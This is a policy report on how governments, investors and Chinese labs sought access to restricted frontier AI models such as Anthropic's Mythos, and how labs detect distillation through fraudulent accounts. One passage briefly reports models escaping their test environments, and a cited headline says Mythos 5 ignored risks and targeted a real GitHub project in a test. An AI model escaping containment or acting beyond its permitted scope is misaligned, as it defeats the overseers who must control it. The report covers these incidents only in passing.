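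Anthropic's offer to ENISA still had open terms, though some accounts treat it as an agreement. Pisonero Hernández writes in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that an ENISA source said nothing was confirmed, and that the talks turned to "secure access" on the European side. One open question was how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An agency that wants Mythos to search government software has to send the software to the model, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for a time to watch for misuse, so an American company could hold both the code and a list of its faults. The EU therefore had its own reasons to go slowly, even while its politicians complained about the delay.

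On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models. The Commission confirmed that ENISA would still meet the company on 18 June, as already planned, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. The government lifted the order on 30 June, but access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was restored only for a limited group of approved American organisations. On 1 July Regnier said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*).

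The talks ended on 10 September, more than three months after the offer. Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency would not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, includes both confirmations and cites one unnamed person who said that Britain's AISI did not get 5.1 either. If so, withholding 5.1 from ENISA was less of a snub to Brussels than it looked.

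OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, adds that ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since OpenAI was putting Astra on general sale, while Anthropic had never released Mythos generally and an order from its own government had delayed it for weeks. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. A version with its safeguards on would tell the agency less about what an attacker could do with the model.

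### Britain, Japan, South Korea and India

Of the allied governments, Britain had the least need to ask for access. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* shows that AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and was testing Mythos 5 by July, two months before ENISA got it. An Anthropic executive said in mid-April that some British financial institutions would have Mythos Preview the following week.

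Japan sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the US Treasury. Its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised during a visit in May that the Japanese government and the country's financial institutions would have Mythos within two weeks (The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*). The US government appears to have been deciding who got access, since one of its officials made this promise about a private company's product. Access came about a week later than promised. On 3 June Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for cybersecurity, described the decision as an opening to like-minded countries (Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*). Less than two weeks later, Katayama asked the US government to explain why Anthropic had suspended access to its best models,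 according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026).

Kyunghyang Shinmun reported on 10 May that the South Korean government was trying to join Project Glasswing through public research bodies, following the example of Britain's AISI, and that Anthropic's head of global policy was about to meet a vice-minister in Seoul. On 3 June the science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had secured access to Mythos (The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*). A technical agency is an easier partner for a laboratory than a ministry, because it can specify what it will test and who will do the testing.

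India waited longest. By late April the government was seeking "equitable" access for Indian companies, and officials said they did not want to favour some companies over others. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said the electronics ministry was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and the vendors already testing the model (Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). Those vendors can use Mythos to examine the software they sell to India and pass on the repairs, so India could benefit without its own account. US officials would probably have called the vendors intermediaries if a Chinese ministry had approached them.

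In July India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that the formal process was still under negotiation and that US export restrictions remained a hurdle. Meanwhile, the country's computer emergency team, CERT-In, had set up a "war room" where it searched code with other models that offered an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos' capabilities. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) does not explain the basis for this estimate, so it shows only that officials thought the substitutes useful. CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November. IT ministry sources said the agency would route material to the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem" (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026)).

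### What allies can do besides ask

Since 2 August 2026 the EU has had legal power to demand access to AI models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the developer complies with the Act or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 55, which The Next Web cites as the source of the power to demand access, sets out developers' duties.

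The power lets the Commission's evaluators examine a model to supervise its developer. It would not have given Cuerpo what he asked for, because it does not entitle a Spanish bank to search its own software with Mythos, or ENISA to do so on the bank's behalf.

It also depends on the model being on the European market. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had escaped from their test environments, and experts doubted that the Act covered the incidents. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that an escaped model can affect the EU market (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). It is also difficult to determine whether the Act covers a restricted model. Supplying one to a few European companies probably puts it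 on the market, since the Act does not require a sale to the general public. But a developer that wanted to avoid an evaluation could exclude European companies, which would make Europe worse off than before.

A European Commission fine cannot cancel a US government order. If the US government forbids foreign access, the company has to break one law or the other, and it is more exposed to US enforcement because most of its offices, staff and computers are in the United States. The Commission would also need people to do the testing. The Next Web puts the AI Office's initial enforcement team at 36 people for all general-purpose models.

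The EU's enforcement power probably gave Anthropic a reason not to let the talks continue for the rest of the year, but the Commission has not said whether the law contributed to the September deal. Regnier had said in May that the EU would ensure access "if needed" once enforcement began, and Anthropic handed over the model five weeks after it did. However, the company had made its offer in May, before the power existed, and the main obstacles after that were the US order and the disagreement over terms.

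Other governments are looking for substitutes. South Korea's science minister wants a home-grown model with security skills by the end of 2026 and hopes it will one day match Mythos, according to a report on SoylentNews. Germany's innovation agency has a €125 million programme for European frontier laboratories, a small sum by the industry's standards. These plans will not help anyone this year, but they may make the next request easier to refuse, because a country with a passable model of its own loses less if it is refused.

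### Why the allies got a different answer

The allies' argument was almost identical to the Chinese one. Krishnan said that Mythos could find old faults in widely used software. Katayama said that Japanese banks must not fall behind, and Cuerpo said that companies had to be able to defend themselves. A Chinese official could have said all of this just as truthfully about Chinese banks. If the different answers were justified, it must be because of who was asking and what they would do with the model.

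Friendship with the United States is the criterion that best fits the outcomes. The Financial Times, citing one person, listed the countries in the June expansion, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the list at third hand. The list includes Japan, South Korea, Australia and seven EU members. It also includes India and Switzerland, which have no defence treaty with Washington, so the criterion is broader than formal alliance.

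Such a rule is defensible even though friendly governments also spy and hack, because they have more to lose if they misuse a model. Japan relies on the United States for its defence, and would risk that protection as well as its account if it used Mythos to attack American networks. China has no such relationship to lose. If it did the same, Anthropic could close its account, and Washington could add to sanctions that it is already considering for other reasons.

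However, the rule did not make access reliable. The June order cut off allies along with everyone else, and AISI, the most trusted foreign tester, apparently did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Organisations in seven EU countries seem to have been on the June list while the EU's agency was still negotiating.

The security of the recipient is a more neutral test, because an applicant from any country could in principle pass it. Anthropic requires each new organisation to meet its security requirements before it gets access, and a tester who loses a password may do as much harm as one who intends to cause it. But the test may not justify refusing a Chinese applicant, since a large Chinese bank may well guard its accounts better than a small European agency does. The danger with the bank is that the Chinese state can lawfully demand what it finds. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires vulnerabilities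 to be reported, within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. The Chinese rule also covers vulnerabilities that nobody has used yet, which are the ones an intelligence service would want most.

Choosing partners by end use, as Anthropic describes it, would favour China. The company looked for organisations whose software is so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. China's grid operators and payment companies meet that criterion more easily than almost any applicant in Belgium or New Zealand. The criterion makes sense for choosing among applicants who are already trusted, but it doesn't help a developer decide whom to trust, since every applicant says that the purpose is defence and the developer can check this only partly, from the logs.

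Reciprocity explains some of the British success. In return for access, AISI gave Anthropic skilled tests and a public report that other governments believed. ENISA could do the same in time. Goodwill towards Washington was not enough to earn access. Axios noted that the EU and several European governments had signed up to Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in the week before the June order ended, while the White House was still restricting their access. China could also cite the generosity of its companies, which let anyone, including American laboratories, download some of their best models. But they offer these models to everyone without being asked, so the releases give Anthropic no assurance about how a Chinese institute would use Mythos.

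Neither Anthropic nor the White House has published criteria for access, and Anthropic's security requirements are not public. A government that has to wait therefore can't tell whether it failed a security check, Washington objected, or Anthropic lacked spare computing capacity. It could fix a security problem itself, but to overcome an objection it would have to lobby in Washington, as Japan and India did.

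## Investors, partnerships and data centres abroad

Japan and India lobbied for Mythos from outside, but some governments own part of the companies that make such models. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, holds shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The state fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 launched MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). G42 is also building a data centre campus with OpenAI. A man in Sheikh Tahnoon's position who wanted a restricted model could call the chief executive of a company in which his fund owns shares worth billions, without needing a scholar to raise the subject in Singapore.

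No public document shows a Gulf investor asking a laboratory for a restricted model, although the Emirates want governments like theirs to have a say in the rules on access. The evidence consists of contracts, stock market filings and a leaked memo, which show who owns what but reveal little about private conversations.

### How money becomes a claim on a model

Most shares carry votes, but shareholders vote on directors and mergers, and hardly ever on who may use a product. A board seat is more useful, because directors see confidential plans and can question managers about them. Some investors settle for an observer, who attends board meetings without voting and hears much of the same information.

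Investors and lenders can also negotiate a right to information. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) points out that a lender obtains vetoes and requires the borrower to report to it, even though it owns no shares. These reports are mostly about money. If they covered what an unreleased model can do, they would amount to a briefing, the lowest grade of access.

A customer contract can give a government much more than shares do. It can guarantee computing capacity during shortages, or early query access to new models. A state that is both a shareholder and a customer can also make concessions in one role in exchange for benefits in the other, without anyone writing down the link.

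Data centres abroad create a separate risk because a developer has to load a model's weights onto the machines that run it, whether they are at home or in Abu Dhabi. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips need them unencrypted to run the model, so protection then depends on special hardware and on who can get near it. The host government controls the police and the power supply and could seize the machines, although getting usable weights out of them might be difficult.

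An investor can influence a laboratory without any contractual right, because a laboratory that hopes a fund will invest again has a reason to be agreeable. The Emirati state news agency WAM reported in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026, and that this was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company.

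### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic initially ruled out money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, Semafor reports. In July 2025, a leaked message from Dario Amodei to his staff showed that he had changed his mind (Kurko (2025), *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). The company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he wanted the money to help Anthropic stay competitive at the frontier, and that he put the capital available in the Gulf at $100 billion or more.

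There are two separate objections to Gulf money. The first is that it will make authoritarian rulers richer, which no contract can prevent if the investment does well. The second is that it will give them influence over the technology, which a company can address by selling shares that carry no say in its decisions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. His memo is good evidence that he saw a moral downside to the investment and accepted it, but not that any investor asked for anything, since he wrote it before the deals and nine months before Anthropic had a model that it refused to sell.

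The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. A person familiar with the deal said the fund liked Anthropic's position in business software and code generation, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 (WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026*, 2026). In May it joined a $65 billion round, which closed while European governments were still asking for Mythos.

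Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The sale, including private placements, raised more than $107 billion (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts the gain for Abu Dhabi's MGX at about $20 billion. An Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies that same week (Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026)).

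Anthropic's listing documents contain little information about Gulf ownership. They list only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as large shareholders, and generally leave out investors with less than 5%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a foreign state could own nearly $75 billion of Anthropic without being named. Even a fuller list might not show whose money is behind a stake, because MGX has raised close to $50 billion from outside investors for its AI fund, according to Dina's *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (2026).

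The documents are clearer about who controls Anthropic. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. MGX cannot outvote the founders, whatever kind of share it holds. Going public should also make private briefings harder, because US rules bar public companies from giving some shareholders market-moving information before the rest, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential.

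So the Gulf funds received shares and a very large profit. No public evidence suggests that they received, or asked for, a board seat at Anthropic or any use of Mythos. MGX also seems to behave like an ordinary investor. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that in October the board discussed selling some holdings to return money to MGX's own backers, and a fund that wanted a lasting hold on the laboratories would be slower to sell.

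xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, is in a similar position. MGX and the Qatari fund both invested in it, as did HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's state fund backs. But xAI has announced no restricted model like Mythos, so foreign governments have had less to ask it for.

Two American companies, Amazon and Google, invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that relying on so few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If Abu Dhabi came to supply computing power on the same scale, Anthropic would have the same problem with a foreign government.

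### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had been worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies. Under the deal, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, and to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

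In this case the American company was the investor, and it gained influence over its partner, G42. It received shares and a board seat, which gave it a view of what G42 was doing. G42 received capital, cloud capacity and a respectable sponsor in Washington.

G42 did not get the most sensitive technology at first. Smith said in May 2024 that a later phase might include exporting advanced chips and even model weights, but he gave no timetable, and the US Commerce Department would have had to approve the exports. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a foreign partner receiving weights. But it hardly counts as an informal request for a restricted model, because it was an open commercial negotiation that the US government knew about, two years before Mythos.

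Microsoft now plans to spend more than $7.9 billion in the Emirates between 2026 and 2029, which would bring its total since 2023 to $15.2 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). No public account describes G42 breaking its assurances or Microsoft penalising it. This could mean that the conditions work, or that outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

### OpenAI in the Emirates

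OpenAI has gone further than the other laboratories in combining investment, infrastructure and sales in one country. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster, with G42 and several other companies. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi (Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*). In June 2026 officials expected the campus's first 500 megawatts to start operating before the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

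In November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Abu Dhabi, and the emirate announced four agreements with the company. One is a pilot to help officials check food import applications. Another is a five-year plan for OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 business, to spread OpenAI's technology through the UAE's government, companies and schools. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments with OpenAI's help (The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). Mubadala already has an indirect interest in OpenAI through MGX, which it co-founded.

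The agreement with the state oil company, ADNOC, is the most informative about where the models will be. ADNOC said that OpenAI's GPT models would run on "in-country inference infrastructure in the UAE", as ANI's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* reports. Inference means running a model rather than training it. If ADNOC's statement is accurate, the weights of at least one OpenAI model are or soon will be on machines in the Emirates. ADNOC did not specify which models would run there, who operates the machines or who holds the encryption keys.

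The deal also includes help with cybersecurity through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). The deal may have brought a Gulf partner close to getting a restricted tool, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers three days later. But no announcement names ADNOC as one of those customers. If ADNOC did apply, it did so openly and in its own name, through a formal channel.

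Abu Dhabi is therefore OpenAI's shareholder, host and customer. Its stake may soon grow, because OpenAI was discussing new investment with MGX around the time of Altman's visit, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian business magazine Inc. These ties would give an Emirati official who wanted GPT-6 Cyber a very good opportunity to seek it, but the record contains no evidence that anyone has used them this way.

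### How the safeguards can fail

The simplest protection is to issue non-voting shares, such as the Class N Anthropic shares that Amazon and Google hold. But these generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and a company can't fully control who that buyer is. In March 2024, more than a year before Amodei's memo, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold much of its Anthropic stake, and a company belonging to Mubadala bought about $500 million of it. The bigger weakness is that a fund without votes can still apply pressure by declining to invest again, and votes were never the most likely means of pressure.

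Caps on stakes limit an investor's ownership more than its financial exposure. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing, but it also holds convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to about 23.8%. The filing states that Amazon "has elected not to waive" its cap, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. This wording implies that Amazon could have waived the cap, and a cap that an investor can waive doesn't protect anyone from that investor. A state could also get around a cap by spreading its money over several funds that each stay below it.

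US foreign-investment review should catch the more dangerous terms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it. For a small stake in a company with critical technology, the committee's powers depend on whether the investor also gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions. A state fund that accepts none of these can usually invest without review. That is reasonable, but the committee judges the rights in the contract, which will not include a favour the investor asks for informally years later. The committee is also exposed to diplomacy, because its chairman is Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary who promised Mythos to Japan.

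Keeping the weights at home is a stronger protection, because a customer in Abu Dhabi can send questions to a data centre in Texas without ever being near the weights. The difficulty is commercial, since an oil company may not want decades of data about its wells to leave the country, and a government that has paid for a data centre expects it to be used.

A developer could compromise by sending only its ordinary models abroad, but this works only if the restricted model is a separate one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model underneath, so a thief who copied the weights of the public version would in effect have the restricted one too. A developer with this design would need any data centre that hosts the public version to be secure enough for the restricted one.

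Audit rights let a company check that its partner is keeping its promises. The auditors need to enter a building in another country, and the host government can delay them or decide what they see. If they find a breach, the company has to be willing to act on it. In 2024, Microsoft could have left its partnership with G42 without losing much. Now that it has committed $15.2 billion to the United Arab Emirates, it would have far more to lose by accusing G42 of a breach. OpenAI will be in the same position if it comes to rely on Abu Dhabi for a gigawatt of computing power.

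### The case for the partnerships

Computing power is probably the largest benefit of these deals. Frontier models need enormous amounts of electricity, and during his November visit Altman named energy as one of OpenAI's main constraints. The Emirates can offer power, land and money together. New data centres could even shorten the queue for Mythos, if limited computing power is part of the reason for it.

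Anthropic's need for capital was a strong argument for accepting foreign investment in July 2025, but it is weaker now. By the middle of 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. It then raised about $100 billion more from the public and its business partners. Anthropic could probably refuse an unwelcome request from MGX today without much financial harm. That may change, because it has also agreed to about $900 billion of future payments, nearly all for computing. The Business Times calculates that its cash and the new money would cover about a quarter of them.

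The political argument is that the Emirates will buy advanced AI from somebody. If American companies refuse to sell it, Chinese companies may, and Washington would then have no conditions to enforce. The G42 agreement supports this, since G42 gave up Chinese equipment to get American technology. The shared investments also mean that Abu Dhabi, like Japan, has something to lose by misusing a model. Abu Dhabi would risk its chip supplies and a $20 billion gain.

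The same ties make it harder for the American laboratories to refuse, especially when the partner is difficult to replace. Anthropic can quickly find other shareholders on the Nasdaq. OpenAI would need much longer to replace a gigawatt of computing power, so its data centre in Abu Dhabi gives the Emirates more leverage than MGX's shareholdings do.

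## Resellers, subsidiaries and false accounts

Barred users can reach a laboratory's models through somebody else's account, even if they own no shares in the laboratory. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the laboratories, chiefly Anthropic. They can see the traffic on their own systems, but they also want the US government to punish the Chinese companies they accuse. Their figures are the best available, but outsiders can check very few of them.

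The most respectable intermediary is a subsidiary. A Chinese company can own a firm in Singapore that signs up under its own name, with a real office and bank account. A reseller buys access in bulk and sells it on, often to people it knows little about. Other companies build a model into their own software. A coding assistant, for example, might pass its users' questions to Claude, so the users deal only with the assistant's maker. People also open accounts under false identities, and some resellers open thousands. These methods all provide query access, whereas a bribed employee might be able to supply the weights.

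When a customer builds Anthropic's models into its own software, Anthropic's commercial terms limit the software's users, as well as the customer, to Anthropic's list of supported regions. The customer has to enforce this limit on its users, since Anthropic may see only the customer's account.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claims that the Chinese company MiniMax used an undisclosed shell company to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts needs no account, so closing accounts affects it only if it runs out of suppliers.

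### The ownership rule

Anthropic's regional restrictions did not exclude foreign subsidiaries until 4 September 2025, when the company changed its terms. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the terms now bar organisations controlled through their ownership from places where Anthropic does not permit its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in those places.

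Control is therefore the general test, and majority ownership is one form of control. The difference matters when ownership runs through a chain of companies.

Suppose a barred Chinese parent owns 55% of a holding company outside China, which owns 60% of a Singapore firm. The parent's economic interest in the Singapore firm is only 33% (0.55 × 0.60). But the parent can normally outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the Singapore firm's other shareholders, so in practice the parent can choose the directors of both.

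Anthropic's rule bars this firm however its shares are counted, because it is controlled from China through both links. It is less clear whether the firm also falls under the 50% clause, since Anthropic gives no method for counting indirect shares. Multiplying the shares gives 33%, which is too little. When the US Treasury enforces sanctions, it treats a company majority-owned by a sanctioned party as sanctioned too, and counts that company's holdings in full. By that method the relevant figure is 60%.

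Multiplying ownership stakes is a poor way to judge control. If the Chinese parent held 33% of the Singapore firm directly and a local family held the other 67%, the multiplied figure would be the same, but the family would normally control the firm. Anthropic's rule would generally allow that firm access.

The control test also covers a parent that owns 40% and has a contractual right to appoint the chief executive. But Anthropic would have to know about the contract, and company registers in many countries don't show who ultimately controls a shareholder. The 50% clause is easier to apply than the control test, but companies can also evade it more easily.

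Anthropic justifies the rule by citing the Chinese state's legal power over companies, regardless of what their staff want. This is a reason to treat all Chinese-controlled companies alike, including those that have done nothing wrong. The Decoder noted that the Financial Times thought ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected.

The rule cost Anthropic some business. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the effect on revenue was in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic has since spoken of several hundred million dollars. Both figures come from the company, and no independent check of either seems to exist. They are at least plausible, since Anthropic was selling at a rate of more than $5 billion a year in August 2025, and $300 million would have been about 6% of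 that. The net loss was probably smaller, because some barred companies kept using Claude through resellers, who presumably paid Anthropic for part of that use.

### What Anthropic says it found

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is the main use of false accounts that Anthropic has described. The answers are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers, and the trainer can use those scores to improve the weaker model. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models secretly and against its terms.

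Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. An exchange is roughly one request and its answer.

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of illicitly accessing Claude. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports its claim of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. On 10 September Anthropic published a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) includes the report's list of seven laboratories.

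| Firm | February report | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | – | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | Accused of running a proxy service |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | – | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | – | Over 3.4 million (June to July) |
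| SenseTime | – | – | Accused of buying transcripts |
| Xiaomi | – | – | Accused of diverting users' requests to Claude |

The four totals in the September column add up to about 190 million. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The account numbers are harder to reconcile. According to the June letter, Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 1,150 exchanges each. The September report describes many more exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts, averaging up to about 43,000 each. Alibaba's operators may have switched to fewer and busier accounts. Anthropic may also have counted differently, since Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the 3,500 accounts all used the same fixed instruction.

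The figures also don't measure how fast distillation is growing. The campaigns lasted different lengths of time, and Anthropic was improving its detection between reports, so some of the increase may be traffic it would previously have missed.

Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot passed on nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers got better answers, and Moonshot got realistic training data without having to invent questions. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

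### How the company named the culprits

Tracing an account to a reseller is much easier than tracing it to the laboratory that hired the reseller. One network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic still attributed each campaign in the report "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

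The evidence varies from firm to firm. Accounts tied to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Data in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A legitimate customer might also switch quickly to a better model, so the switch is useful evidence only in combination with the other details.

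Anthropic has described this evidence without publishing the records behind it. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave it some support on 8 September, when they issued an alert, reported by Exame, naming six Chinese companies: StepFun and five that are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies said the companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, including OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's. The alert is stronger support if the agencies have their own intelligence, but it may partly repeat Anthropic's findings, which the company shares with the authorities.

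The accused companies have mostly said little. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained its V3 model on data gathered from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. That denial is narrow and covers only one model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its latest model.

Critics also point to Anthropic's own record. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, music publishers are suing the company for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this copying was fair use. The comparison weakens its moral complaint against Alibaba, but has no bearing on whether Alibaba opened the accounts.

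### Washington takes up the complaint

The US government also made the accusation in April. A State Department cable of 24 April told diplomats around the world to warn their hosts about the "extraction and distillation" of American models, and said a separate message had gone to Beijing. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report, says the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three firms Anthropic had accused in February. The Chinese embassy called the allegations groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

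The cable was partly a warning to customers. It said that distilled models are much cheaper and can seem to match the originals on some tests, but are worse overall. If so, distillation is a less complete substitute for access to the originals than some of the alarm suggests. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the campaign as an extension of older American complaints about stolen intellectual property, and predicted export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

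In June, US senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, were planning an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms found to be improperly training their models on American models' answers. Anthropic had asked for penalties of this kind in its letter.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, shortly before the US Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to help develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot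 AI of stealing US technology*).

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to train K3. Several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

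Xian's reply refutes the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but it is weaker against Kratsios's actual allegation that Fable had helped. A developer first trains a large model on vast amounts of data, which takes far longer than two weeks, and then refines it for particular tasks. Answers from another model are most useful during refinement. Fifteen days is very short even for that, but Moonshot could have made some use of Fable. Anthropic had also introduced Fable in June, before a US order took it offline.

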